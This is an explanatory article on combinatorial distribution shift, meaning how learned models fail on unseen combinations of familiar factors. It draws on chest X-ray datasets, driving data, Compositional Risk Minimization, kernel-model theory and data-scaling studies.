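# How learned models fail on new combinations of familiar factors, in medical imaging and autonomous systems

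## What does it mean to meet familiar factors in a new combination?

Combinatorial shift is a mismatch between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it receives in use, in which each condition is familiar but some conditions occur together for the first time. For example, a driving system may have trained on snow, darkness and country roads, but never on a snowy country road in the dark. The problem matters most in fields such as medical imaging and automated driving, where errors can hurt people and nobody can collect examples of every combination.

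Chest X-rays offer a small, much-studied case. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall, so that part or all of the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. On an X-ray the air is a dark rim without lung texture, often hard to spot, while the drain appears as two thin, parallel white lines. Either can be present or absent, which makes four kinds of image. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, report that one of the four is nearly missing from CANDID-PTX, a collection of chest X-rays:

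| | Chest drain | No chest drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Patients under treatment | Patients without a drain, or not yet treated |
| No pneumothorax | **About 1% of all images** | Healthy patients and those with other conditions |

Such patients exist, since a drain can stay in place after the pneumothorax has resolved, and doctors also use drains to remove fluid. The real test set had only 16 images of such patients, so Pérez-García and colleagues made hundreds more by editing the pneumothorax out of existing X-rays. A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX misread most of the edited images.

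Pneumothorax and drain are *factors*, properties that vary across the images. Each factor can take the *value* "present" or "absent". A *combination* consists of one value for each factor and corresponds to one cell of the table. The *support* of a dataset is the set of combinations that occur in it.

Support belongs to a dataset, and another hospital may fill the same table quite differently. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, describe 6,258 X-rays from Munich. Of these, 1,082 show a pneumothorax with a drain, 394 a pneumothorax without one, 4,155 neither, and 627 a drain alone. The cell that holds 1% of CANDID-PTX holds 10% of the Munich images. In the test portion of ChestX-ray14, a large American collection, it holds 41%, going by the counts that Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) give in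 *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*

That last figure is unreliable because a classifier, not a person, labelled the drains in the X-rays without pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Wrong factor labels put images in the wrong cells, which can make a cell look full or empty when it isn't.

### The definition

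*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) defines the shift for any number of factors. Let x be the input, such as an image, and z = (z₁, …, zₘ) its combination of m factor values. The training data follow a distribution p(x, z) = p(z) p(x|z), where p(z) is how often each combination occurs and p(x|z) describes the inputs that a given combination produces. After deployment, the data follow a second distribution, q(x, z) = q(z) q(x|z).

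Let Zᵢ be the set of values that factor i takes in training. The Cartesian product

Z× = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₘ

then contains every way of picking one familiar value per factor. Call the support of the training data T and the support in use U. The shift is combinatorial when two conditions hold:

- p(x|z) = q(x|z) for every z in Z×. A given combination produces the same kinds of images in training and in use, and only the frequencies of the combinations change.
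- U lies inside Z× but not inside T. Some combinations in use are new, and none of them includes a new value.

The unseen cells therefore lie in Z× minus T. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that predict the effects of a robot's actions, calls this region the combinatorial gap. For example, the bird pictures in Waterbirds vary in two factors, the bird (waterbird or landbird) and the background (water or land). Mahajan and colleagues train on three of the four cells, so the gap is the remaining cell, waterbirds on land.

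The first condition is an assumption about the world that training data cannot confirm inside the gap, because no training images come from there.

Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, use a similar picture, but with a two-by-two grid of blocks instead of single cells. Each block can hold many combinations, such as half of all objects under half of all lighting conditions. Training covers three of the blocks, and the fourth may not appear until the model is in use.

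Positions and speeds vary continuously, so their combinations can't be listed and counted, and researchers have to decide how sparse the data must be before a combination counts as unfamiliar. In one of the tasks that Nam and colleagues adapted, expert runs show an agent pushing a block to a target. When the agent is far from the block, it nearly always moves toward it. A new task requires the agent to avoid the block, which pairs familiar positions with familiar movements in unfamiliar ways. To make sure that only the combination was new, Nam and colleagues first checked each factor separately. Every value had to fall within the training range, and at least 95% of samples had to pass each of two tests of closeness to the training data. They then measured how much of the new task fell where training data were dense, considering positions and movements jointly.

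### Changes that are not combinatorial shift

Changes other than new combinations can cause failures that look similar. For example, a model may be trained mostly on healthy patients and then used on a ward where most patients are ill. If every combination of factors on the ward also occurred in training, only the frequency of each combination has changed.

A rare combination is harder to tell apart from a missing one. The drain-only cell in CANDID-PTX is rare rather than missing. So are the smaller cells in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026), which applies the drain table to current foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data. In its training sets, 75% of pneumothorax cases have a drain, and its test images are split equally among the four cells. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can make rare images count for more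 by weighting each one by q(z)/p(z), its combination's frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. This cannot help with a missing combination, because when p(z) is zero there is no image to weight.

A new factor value is a separate case. If a hospital buys a scanner that none of the training hospitals owned, no combination in Z× includes that scanner, because Z× contains only combinations of known values.

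The relation between input and label can also change while the images stay the same. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025), the report of a competition in reading chest X-rays, contains an example. The label "No Finding" originally meant that an image showed none of 14 listed conditions. When the list grew to 26, the label could become wrong for an image that had correctly carried it, because the image might show one of the 12 added conditions.

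An earlier attempt to sort shifts by their factors is that of Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They also hold p(x|z) fixed, and they name three kinds of change:

- *Spurious correlation*: two factors go together in training but not in use, as when a set of drawn shapes contains mostly blue ellipses and red hearts.
- *Low-data drift*: some factor value is scarce in training.
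- *Unseen data shift*: some factor value is absent from training.

In this scheme, combinatorial shift is an extreme case of spurious correlation, where the correlation is so strong that some combinations of factors have probability zero. The scheme has no separate name for it. Redefining a label such as "No Finding" falls outside the scheme because it changes which images belong to a given z.

Wiles and colleagues treat their three kinds of shift as building blocks, and real shifts tend to combine them. When Rudolph and colleagues tested CheXNet, a model trained on ChestX-ray14, on the Munich X-rays, both the hospital and the mix of drains and disease differed from the training data. They attributed the model's poor results to the drains by comparing its results across combinations of drain and disease.

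Pérez-García and colleagues reproduced a flaw of some COVID-19 detectors by taking every positive X-ray from one source and every negative X-ray from another. They class the resulting problem as acquisition shift, meaning a change in equipment or imaging procedure. It is also combinatorial by the definition above, because both sources and both diagnoses are familiar but two of the four combinations of source and diagnosis are missing.

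### Recombination and extrapolation

*Recombination* means correctly handling an unseen combination of familiar values. *Extrapolation beyond range* means correctly handling a value outside those in the training data, such as fog thicker than any the model trained on. A successful demonstration of recombination can be mistaken for extrapolation. Mahajan and colleagues give the example of a blue elephant riding a bicycle on the Moon. The scene is startling, but blue objects, elephants, bicycles and moonscapes are all common in pictures, so an image generator that draws it has combined known parts. This doesn't show whether the generator could draw an animal absent from its training data. Similarly, a car that copes with its first snowy country road at night gives no evidence about how it would handle volcanic ash.

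The terminology adds to the confusion, because Mahajan et al. and Simchowitz et al. both use "extrapolation" to mean reaching new combinations of known values.

Whether an input counts as a new value or a new combination also depends on how someone lists the factors. For a model trained on red objects and blue objects, purple is a new value if the dataset records colour as a name, but a new combination of familiar values if it records separately whether red and blue are present. A claim that a model extrapolates therefore means little without the list of factors and the training range of each.

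### Familiar factors, unfamiliar images

A combination of familiar values can still produce an image unlike any in the training data. The support defined so far is *factor support*, the set of combinations z with p(z) > 0. There is also *observation support*, the set of images x with p(x) > 0, where

p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x|z), summed over all z.

An image belongs to the observation support if at least one training combination can produce it. Images from a new combination may fall inside or outside that set.

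*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) illustrates the difference with artificial pictures of rooms. A couch and a framed painting can share a room without much affecting each other, since one stands on the floor and the other hangs on the wall. But a couch and a coffee table both take up floor space, so one may hide part of the other or be in a different place than it would be on its own. This is an *interaction*, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

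Chest drains may have a version of the same problem. Pérez-García and colleagues explain that a drain that removes air points toward the top of the chest, while one that removes fluid points toward the bottom. If nearly all the drains in the training data treat a pneumothorax, a drain in an image without a pneumothorax may also be in an unfamiliar place. A yes-or-no factor for "drain" would not record the drain's position.

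Mahajan and colleagues assume that every combination of factors can produce every possible image, even if only with minuscule probability. Under that assumption, a new combination never produces an image outside the observation support, which is the set of images that the training combinations could produce. The assumption helps little with a finite set of real X-rays, because images with minuscule probability will in practice be missing from it.

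### How fast the combinations multiply

With m factors of d values each, the table has dᵐ cells, so each added factor multiplies the total by d. *Reproducing and Improving CheXNet* (2025) applies this count to ChestX-ray14, whose 14 yes-or-no disease labels allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. Only 836 of these occur in the dataset's 112,120 images, so its combinatorial coverage, the share of possible combinations that appear, is about 5%. More than half of the images carry no disease label. The dataset in *CXR-LT 2024* has 377,110 images and 45 labels, which in principle allow 2⁴⁵ combinations, about 35 trillion. Including the scanner, the hospital or the patient's age as factors would increase that number further.

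Many of these cells describe combinations that cannot occur. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which deals with language models, lets the set of target combinations exclude incompatible ones. The dangerous combinations are those that can occur but are out of a data collector's reach. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) builds this limit on data collection into its definition of a valid training set.

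Roads have the same structure. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents a vehicle's surroundings as a set of tuples, each with one value per attribute, like the drain table with more columns. The driving data in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) have four road types, three daylight conditions and three road-surface conditions, which combine into 36 cells. Rural roads make up 4% of the data, night 9%, and snow or ice 5%. If these three were independent, rural driving at night on snow or ice would make up 0.04 × 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.018% of the data, or about 11 minutes in 1,000 hours. They are surely not independent, since winter nights are long, so the true share could be several times higher and still be tiny. Adding ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether a pedestrian is present, would turn the 36 cells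 into 36,864.

The combination of factors around a car changes throughout the day, as dusk falls or a wet road begins to freeze. In a hospital, a new scanner scans each of the department's diseases for the first time as patients come in, and treatment changes what an X-ray shows while the disease is healing.

The empty cells follow a pattern, because records of competent behaviour leave out whatever competent people avoid. Doctors put drains into patients who need them, and experts in the block-pushing task head for the block because they have to push it, so certain factors occur together. Nam and colleagues note that pooling data from several ways of acting may not fill the gaps, since it is often unknown which situations can arise at all. The missing combinations appear when routine breaks down, for instance when a driver takes an icy bend too fast.

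## Why can a model that fits its training data fail on an unseen combination?

Suppose that someone has measured a car's braking distance on dry and wet roads, with new and old tyres, but never with old tyres on a wet road:

| | New tyres | Old tyres |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 10 m | 14 m |
| Wet road | 17 m | ? |

If old tyres add the same 4 metres on a wet road as on a dry one, the distance in the empty cell is 14 + 17 − 10 = 21 m. If they instead lengthen the distance by the same 40%, it is 14 × 17 / 10 = 23.8 m. But old tyres may also have too little tread to clear the water, and then the distance could be 35 m or more. A rule that allows for this includes a free interaction term, w, which applies only when the tyres are old and the road is wet. The rule predicts 21 + w, but the measurements don't constrain w because none was taken with old tyres on a wet road.

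All three rules fit the known distances exactly, so a model's fit to the training data can't show which rule it has learned. More measurements from the same three cells would make the 10, 14 and 17 more precise but wouldn't narrow down the fourth number. A held-out test set from the same cells doesn't help either. Two models can have the same *in-distribution accuracy*, meaning accuracy on new examples of the training combinations, while one predicts 21 m for the missing cell and the other 35 m. Training performance therefore can't be used to predict which model will be badly wrong on that cell.

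Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, make the same point about models that generate data from a description of the conditions. If the link between conditions and data is unrestricted, one can change it arbitrarily for an unseen combination without changing the observed data. Predicting the unseen combination therefore requires an assumption about how the factors combine, and that assumption determines which other combinations must be known first.

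### Additive tables and the cells they determine

A table is additive if each factor value makes a fixed contribution whatever the other values are:

y = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + fₘ(zₘ)

Mahajan and colleagues give an exact test for which cells such a table determines. It starts by writing each combination as a *one-hot* code, a list of zeros and ones with one position for each factor value. With the positions in the order new tyres, old tyres, dry road, wet road, the measured cells are:

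- new and dry: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- old and dry: (0, 1, 1, 0)
- new and wet: (1, 0, 0, 1)

The missing cell, old and wet, is (0, 1, 0, 1), and it is a weighted sum of the other three:

(0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0, 1)

The same weights, +1, +1 and −1, turn 14, 17 and 10 into 21.

The *discrete affine hull* of the training combinations is the set of all combinations that one can reach in this way, using weights that may be negative but must add up to 1. If σ(z) is the one-hot code of z, and T is the training support,

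DAff(T) = { z : σ(z) = Σ αₖ σ(z⁽ᵏ⁾) with every z⁽ᵏ⁾ in T and Σ αₖ = 1 }

An additive rule fixes every cell inside the hull and leaves every cell outside it open.

Now suppose that only the two diagonal cells are known, new tyres on a dry road (10 m) and old tyres on a wet road (21 m). Every weighted sum of their codes has the form

α (1, 0, 1, 0) + (1 − α) (0, 1, 0, 1) = (α, 1 − α, α, 1 − α)

Old tyres on a dry road, (0, 1, 1, 0), would require α to be 0 in the first position and 1 in the third. New tyres on a wet road would require the reverse. Neither cell is in the hull, so the diagonal doesn't determine either missing distance. Additivity still requires the two distances to sum to 31 m, but 5 m and 26 m satisfy that as well as 14 m and 17 m do.

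A medical dataset has this diagonal form when the images of each disease come from a different hospital, as in the two-source COVID-19 collections. Even if the effects of disease and hospital on the images were additive, we could not tell from the data which part of the difference between the hospitals' images came from the disease.

For two factors with many values each, Mahajan and colleagues prove a rule that can be applied by hand. Two observed cells belong to the same group if they share a row or column, or if a chain of observed cells links them in this way. Additivity then determines every cell whose row and column both occur in the same group. If five hospitals each contribute patients with a different one of five diseases, each observed cell forms its own group, and the other 20 cells remain undetermined. If the first hospital also contributed patients with the other four diseases,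 all nine observed cells would form a single group, which would determine all 25 cells.

The hull can grow quickly when cells are drawn at random. With m factors of d values each, Mahajan and colleagues show that 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) random draws determine the whole table with a probability of at least 1 − 1/c. For five factors of ten values, about 1,660 draws would determine all 100,000 cells in at least 90% of cases. Data from hospitals and roads follow patterns instead, and even a large dataset can remain split into separate groups if its factors always change together.

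Additivity rules out all interactions, which is a strong assumption. Yi and colleagues show that unseen combinations can still be determined when factors interact in limited ways, provided the data cover those interactions. Suppose there are three yes-or-no factors, and each pair can interact but all three together cannot. The value with all three present then equals the sum of the three values with two present, minus the three values with one present, plus the value with none. With ten such factors, the 56 combinations that have at most two factors present determine all 1,024. (Their theorem concerns probability distributions, so the sums use log-probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) But every interacting pair has to appear somewhere in the training data. In the braking table, the only pair is old tyres and a wet road, which is the missing cell, so allowing pairwise interactions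 brings back the unknown w.

### Low-rank tables

The multiplicative rule is the simplest case of a second kind of structure. Simchowitz and colleagues give each value of the first factor a vector f(x) and each value of the second a vector g(y), and assume that the expected label is their inner product, ⟨f(x), g(y)⟩. The *rank* of the table is the smallest number of components the vectors can have. At rank one, every cell is a product of two numbers, and the predicted value for the missing braking distance is 23.8 m.

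For larger tables, divide the rows and columns into two groups each, so that the table M falls into four blocks, with M₂₂ missing. If the block M₁₁ has the same rank as the whole table, then

M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁺ M₁₂

where M₁₁⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M₁₁, a generalization of 1/M₁₁ to matrices. With single cells as blocks, this is 17 × (1/10) × 14 = 23.8 again.

The rank condition requires that anything that matters in the missing block already appear in M₁₁. It can fail even for a simple additive table. If the true answer for old tyres on a wet road is the additive one, 21, the braking table has rank two, because 10 × 21 is not equal to 14 × 17. M₁₁ is a single cell here, so it has rank one and the formula gives the wrong answer. An additive table would usually meet the condition if M₁₁ had at least two rows and two columns.

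Simchowitz and colleagues also construct a simple case in which a model fits its training data but fails on the missing block. Every label in the table is 1. The model describes each row and each column by two numbers, (1, 0) for the first group and (1, 1) for the second, and predicts each label as the inner product of the row and column vectors. If either the row or the column is in the first group, the inner product is 1 + 0 = 1, so the model fits all three training blocks with zero error. In the missing block, both vectors are (1, 1), so the model predicts 1 + 1 = 2. The second number adds nothing to any prediction in the training blocks, so the training error doesn't penalize it.

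The proposed remedy is to train in two stages. The first stage fits a model with more components than necessary. An intermediate step uses unlabelled examples from the first block to measure how much each component varies there, and removes those that contribute little. In the example, the second number is zero throughout the first block, so this step removes it. The second stage trains a smaller model to fit the labels and to match the trimmed model on the first block.

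Real data tables rarely have exactly low rank. Their *singular values*, which measure how much each successive component contributes, tend to shrink gradually instead of dropping to zero. Earlier theorems for data with missing blocks applied only when the rank was exactly low or the singular values dropped sharply. The two-stage procedure works when they shrink gradually, including at slow rates for which Simchowitz and colleagues have no guarantee for ordinary one-stage training.

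A larger obstacle for medical images is that the theory treats the two factors as separate inputs. A recommendation system receives the user and the film separately, but in an X-ray the disease and the scanner both affect the same pixels. A model has to separate the two factors before it can multiply them.

### Additive energies

Pixels don't add up either. A red square is not a red image plus a square image, and one object may hide another. Additivity at the level of pixels is realistic mainly when each factor controls its own part of the picture. Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM), the method of Mahajan and colleagues, moves the addition elsewhere. It assumes that

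p(x|z) = exp( −E₁(x, z₁) − … − Eₘ(x, zₘ) ) / Z(z)

Each *energy* Eᵢ(x, zᵢ) measures how badly the image x fits one factor value. In Waterbirds, one energy is low if the image looks like a waterbird, and another is low if the background looks like land. Each energy can be any function of the whole image. Z(z) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

After taking logarithms, the factors contribute separate terms for any given image, and the four-cell arithmetic applies again. For waterbirds on land, the missing cell in Waterbirds:

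log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | waterbird, water) + log p(x | landbird, land) − log p(x | landbird, water) + constant

The constant does not depend on the image and follows from the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a model with correct energies for the training combinations is correct throughout the discrete affine hull of those combinations, and that no such guarantee is possible outside it.

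Estimating p(x|z) for whole images would be very expensive, mainly because of Z(z). CRM avoids this by training a classifier:

1. Count how often each combination occurs in the training data. This gives the estimated frequency p̂(z).
2. Train a network that outputs one energy for each factor value, so four numbers for Waterbirds. The score of a combination is s(x, z) + log p̂(z) − B(z), where s(x, z) is minus the sum of its energies and B(z) is an adjustable offset that takes the place of log Z(z). A softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities, runs over the training combinations. Training adjusts the network and the offsets so that the correct combination gets a high probability.
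3. Calculate a new offset B*(z) for every combination, including the missing ones:

   B*(z) = log of the average, over the training images, of exp(s(x, z)) / Σ exp(s(x, z′) + log p̂(z′) − B(z′))

   where the sum runs over the training combinations z′.
4. In use, replace p̂(z) by the frequencies expected there, or by equal frequencies if nobody knows them, and replace B by B*. The softmax now runs over all combinations. To predict the bird alone, add up the probabilities over the backgrounds.

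The third step lets the method handle a missing combination. Training never adjusts that combination's offset, because no image carries its label. But if the energies are correct, the denominator in the formula equals p(x), so averaging the ratio over images drawn from p(x) gives the integral that defines Z(z), without requiring any image of the missing combination.

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the effect with points in a plane that form four clouds, centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The training data omit the cloud at (−1, −1). An ordinary classifier trained to predict which cloud a point belongs to learns only three regions, so it assigns every point in the missing cloud to a neighbouring one. Compositional risk minimization (CRM) recovers all four regions.

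They then tested CRM on four collections of photographs and two of text (MultiNLI and CivilComments). For five of these, they removed one combination from the training and validation data, left the test data unchanged, and repeated this for each combination in turn. NICO++, the sixth, already lacked some combinations in training. The measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination a model handles worst:

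| Dataset | Ordinary training, nothing removed | Ordinary training, one combination removed | Best rival method, one removed | CRM, one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% | 43.0% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 52.0% | 39.0% | 67.8% | 81.8% |
| MetaShift | 63.0% | 60.5% | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| MultiNLI | 68.0% | 7.5% | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 55.9% | 65.7% | 67.9% |
| NICO++ | 35.3% | 35.3% | 36.7% | 40.3% |

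Average accuracy doesn't show how badly a model does on its worst group. With one combination removed from Waterbirds, ordinary training still reaches 77.9% accuracy on average but only 43.0% on the worst group. Much of CRM's gain comes from the recalculated offset. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 78.7% to 55.7%. CRM's lead over the best competing method grows from 14 to 28.9 points in a version of CelebA with five factors instead of two.

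These conditions are favourable, though. In the datasets with a two-by-two table, removing one cell leaves three, and the theorem guarantees success in that case. Even so, the outcome depends on which cell is missing. For the most harmful removal in MultiNLI, CRM scores only 31.0% in the worst group. CRM also needs a label for every factor of every training example, and few hospitals record everything that affects an image.

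Real images depart from the theorem's assumptions in at least two ways. The first is that one factor's appearance can depend on another. For example, a chest drain's direction depends on whether it removes air or fluid, but a single energy for "drain present" can't take into account which disease the patient has. If that energy is learned from patients with a pneumothorax, it will favor drains that point up and penalize those that point down, which are the ones expected in the missing cell. Splitting the factor into two kinds of drain would help only if someone had labelled the kinds.

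The second departure is that some images are too improbable to appear in a finite training set, and images from a missing cell often are. The theorem assumes that the classifier from step 2 is exactly right on these images too, but a network has no examples to correct its energies there, so its accuracy depends on how it happens to generalize.

### How networks fill the empty cell

An ordinary network has no declared rule for combining factors, and yet it will output something for old tyres on a wet road. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, work out what this will be for *kernel models*, which predict from similarity to the training examples:

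f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here K measures how similar the new input x is to the training example xᵢ, and training sets the weights aᵢ. Networks that are very wide or have large initial weights behave approximately like kernel models. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share. For example, a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

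Under this assumption, the prediction is always a sum of contributions from single values and from partial combinations that occurred in training. They call this *conjunction-wise additivity*. With two factors, the output for a training combination is

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

and the last term lets the model fit any training data at all. For an unseen combination, that term is missing, and the output is just f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). However flexible the model was in training, it is additive on the empty cell.

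These models therefore can't solve some tasks. Suppose a model has to output 1 if two items are the same and 0 if they differ, and has seen (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A). An additive rule gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for (B, B) instead of 1. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove more generally that these models can't infer from A = B and B = C that A = C. With three or more factors, the models can generalize in more ways, because the contribution of a pair carries over to new combinations if the pair was in the training data.

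#### Memorization leak

A model can also fail when the factors' true effects simply add together. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and gradient descent, the standard training method, leads a kernel model to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. This setting divides the prediction among all the features that help fit the data, including some that respond only to one specific combination. Those features contribute nothing on an unseen combination, and Lippl and Stachenfeld call the resulting error a *memorization leak*.

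In the braking table, a small change in the similarity measure greatly changes the prediction for the unseen combination. Suppose identical combinations have a similarity of 1 and combinations with no value in common have a similarity of 0. If combinations that share one of the two values have a similarity of 0.5, the kernel model predicts 21 m for old tyres on a wet road, which is the additive answer. If that similarity is 0.4, the model still fits the three measured distances exactly but predicts 13.5 m, which is less than the 17 m for new tyres on the same road.

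Lippl and Stachenfeld derive a formula for a family of such tasks. Each of two factors has a hidden number, the numbers average zero, and the model has to output their sum. Training covers every pair in which at least one factor takes one of p chosen values, which also average zero. On all other pairs, the model predicts the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the share of the representation that encodes each single value. If the representation encodes nothing but single values, S is 0.5 and m is 1. If S is 0.4, then m is 0.67 for p = 1 and 0.89 for p = 4, so wider coverage shrinks the error without removing it. Depth makes it worse. In networks with random weights and the common ReLU activation, adding layers eventually shifts the representation toward whole combinations, until the network amounts to a look-up table of its training data.

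#### Shortcut bias

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data only because the two usually occur together. In another task, the model gets two items and a context that determines which item counts. The answer is the category, 1 or 2, of the item that counts. Training leaves out all cases in which the first item belongs to category 2 and the second to category 1. That leaves three kinds of item pair in each context:

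| First item, second item | Answer when the first counts | Answer when the second counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1 (never in training) | 2 | 1 |

The rule "answer 1 if the first item counts and 2 if the second does" doesn't depend on what the items are, yet it is right in four of the six training cases. It is always wrong in the missing row. Kernel models that rely on this shortcut memorize the two exceptions, fit the training data perfectly, and score 0% on the new combinations. Kernel models with a different depth or activation function score 100% after the same training. A small design choice that doesn't affect the training fit therefore determines whether the model generalizes. When training leaves out only some of the combinations in the bottom row, the shortcut is less accurate on the training data, and many more designs succeed.

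#### Checks on deep networks

To test whether this applies beyond kernel models, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on small photographs. Each input placed several pictures side by side, and each picture's category was the value of one factor.

The predicted sums were too small by a roughly constant proportion, as the formula implies, and adding rows and columns to the training data generally reduced the error. Moving the pictures farther apart also reduced it, though only slightly for vision transformers. In convolutional networks, digits that are close together produce a representation that gives more weight to the whole combination. All three kinds of network did worse than chance on the context task when the entire bottom row was missing, and better than chance when only part of it was missing.

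The experiments match the theory in direction more than in size, since the theory does not bound the errors of deep networks. The equal-similarity assumption also fails for real photographs, where a lorry looks more like a car than like a frog. Lippl and Stachenfeld compensated by reshuffling which category played which role in each of ten repetitions. A hospital cannot reshuffle its diseases, so if two of them look alike, the errors on combinations missing from its training data may follow a pattern that the theory does not account for. Lippl and Stachenfeld also did not test very large models, and the limits of a fixed kernel may not apply to a network that substantially reorganizes its internal features during training.

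### New combinations and new values in a learned simulator

Structure that helps with new combinations need not help with new values. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, tested the two separately on *world models*, which learn from recordings to predict how a physical system will evolve. One of their systems is a simulation of charged particles that move through an electromagnetic field on a grid. They compared three small models:

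- An unstructured network with no physics built in.
- A local model, in which particles affect one another only through the field and all obey the same learned law. The charge enters this law through an unrestricted network.
- A factored model, which is also local but in which the charge multiplies a learned function. The modellers supplied the multiplication, and the model learned the rest.

In the recombination test, the models had to predict scenes with a new mixture of charges, each familiar from training. The score is the share of scenes in which the predicted particles circle in the right direction. The unstructured network got 47%, about what guessing would give. The local model got 89.6%, which Wang and colleagues count as a pass although their threshold was 90%. The factored model got 97.9%.

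In the second test, the charge itself was outside the training range. All training particles had a charge of +1, and the test particles had −1. Wang and colleagues trained each model ten times from different random starting points. The factored model reversed the direction of rotation in all ten runs. The local model did so in five runs, and in only one run for a second system, a ring-shaped cavity. Every orbit in the training data went in the same direction, and the local model mostly predicted that direction regardless of charge.

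The local model passed the first test because locality breaks a new scene into familiar pieces. Each particle's charge and the field strength it meets both appeared in the training data, so the learned law never has to handle an unfamiliar input. A negative charge is unfamiliar, however, and many laws that make the same predictions for a charge of +1 make different ones for −1. This is the same problem as in the braking table, but with a single factor.

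The unstructured network's score shows that recombination here also depended on an assumption the modellers built in, which was locality, as additivity is in CRM. The factored model depended equally on its own assumption. Its error rose to 111 times its normal level when Wang and colleagues changed the width of the particles in the cavity, for which they had supplied no rule. These simulators also received the charge as an exact number. A car's camera does not measure how slippery the road is, so a driving model has to infer this from the image before it can apply any rule about its effect.

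## Do more data and larger pretrained models solve the problem?

A dataset can grow through more images of combinations it already contains or through images of new combinations. The braking table suggests that only new combinations help. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the two separately in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* to see which helps image classifiers.

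Their images have two labelled factors, such as colour and shape. Each factor has n values, so the combinations form an n × n grid. Each value appears in k training combinations, so training covers nk cells and the rest are for testing. With n = 4 and k = 2, each colour appears with two of the four shapes, and training covers eight of the 16 cells. Each cell holds many images, which also differ in unlabelled ways, such as position or background. The images come from five collections: dSprites and FSprites (flat shapes), 3DShapes (objects in a coloured room), Colored-MNIST (coloured handwritten digits) and PUG (photorealistic computer graphics).

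Uselis and colleagues deliberately made the test easy. Each image shows a single object, and from each training run they kept the version of the network that scored best on the unseen combinations. A developer couldn't pick that version without labelled images of those combinations, so the scores are higher than one should expect in practice.

With n = 3 and k = 2, a standard network (ResNet-50) was almost 100% accurate on the six training combinations, but its accuracy at recognizing digits in Colored-MNIST fell by about 78% on the other three. The six training combinations form a single linked group, so an additive rule would have determined the missing three, but the network had learned some other rule. The losses were uneven across factors, and in every dataset at least one factor lost only 3% to 17%. This is what one would expect if the network used the easier factor as a shortcut for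 the harder one.

### More images or more combinations?

With n = 3 and k = 1, Uselis and colleagues increased the training set from 7,500 images to 30,000, or to as many as 120,000 for the two sprite collections. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. But with k = 1, each colour appears with only one shape, as in the diagonal version of the braking table, so no number of images could have closed the gap. A fairer test would add images in a setting where the combinations seen in training are enough to determine the others.

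Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, come closer to that test. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to draw simple shapes on request. One experiment used 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours, with a fixed total of 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 training images. When the images covered more of the combinations, accuracy on the unseen ones rose, even though there were fewer images of each. Adding more images per combination at the same coverage did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images spread over 75% of the combinations, the models drew every missing combination correctly.

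Other pairs of factors mostly followed the same pattern. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations for the factor in the second column, averaged over six runs:

| Factors combined | Factor scored | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
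| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

Shape and count are the exception. At 75% coverage, most of these images show touching objects, which the scoring software merges into one. Objects on the same canvas interfere with each other, as with the couch and the coffee table, and the models didn't learn to keep them apart when coverage increased.

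New factor values were much harder than new combinations. At 75% coverage, the position-and-size models drew the right size for 99.7% of unseen combinations, but only 21.8% of the time when the size was outside the training range. For models trained on a single factor, increasing the data from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to how well they extrapolated to new values. A model about 14 times larger did better on count and position but not on size or rotation.

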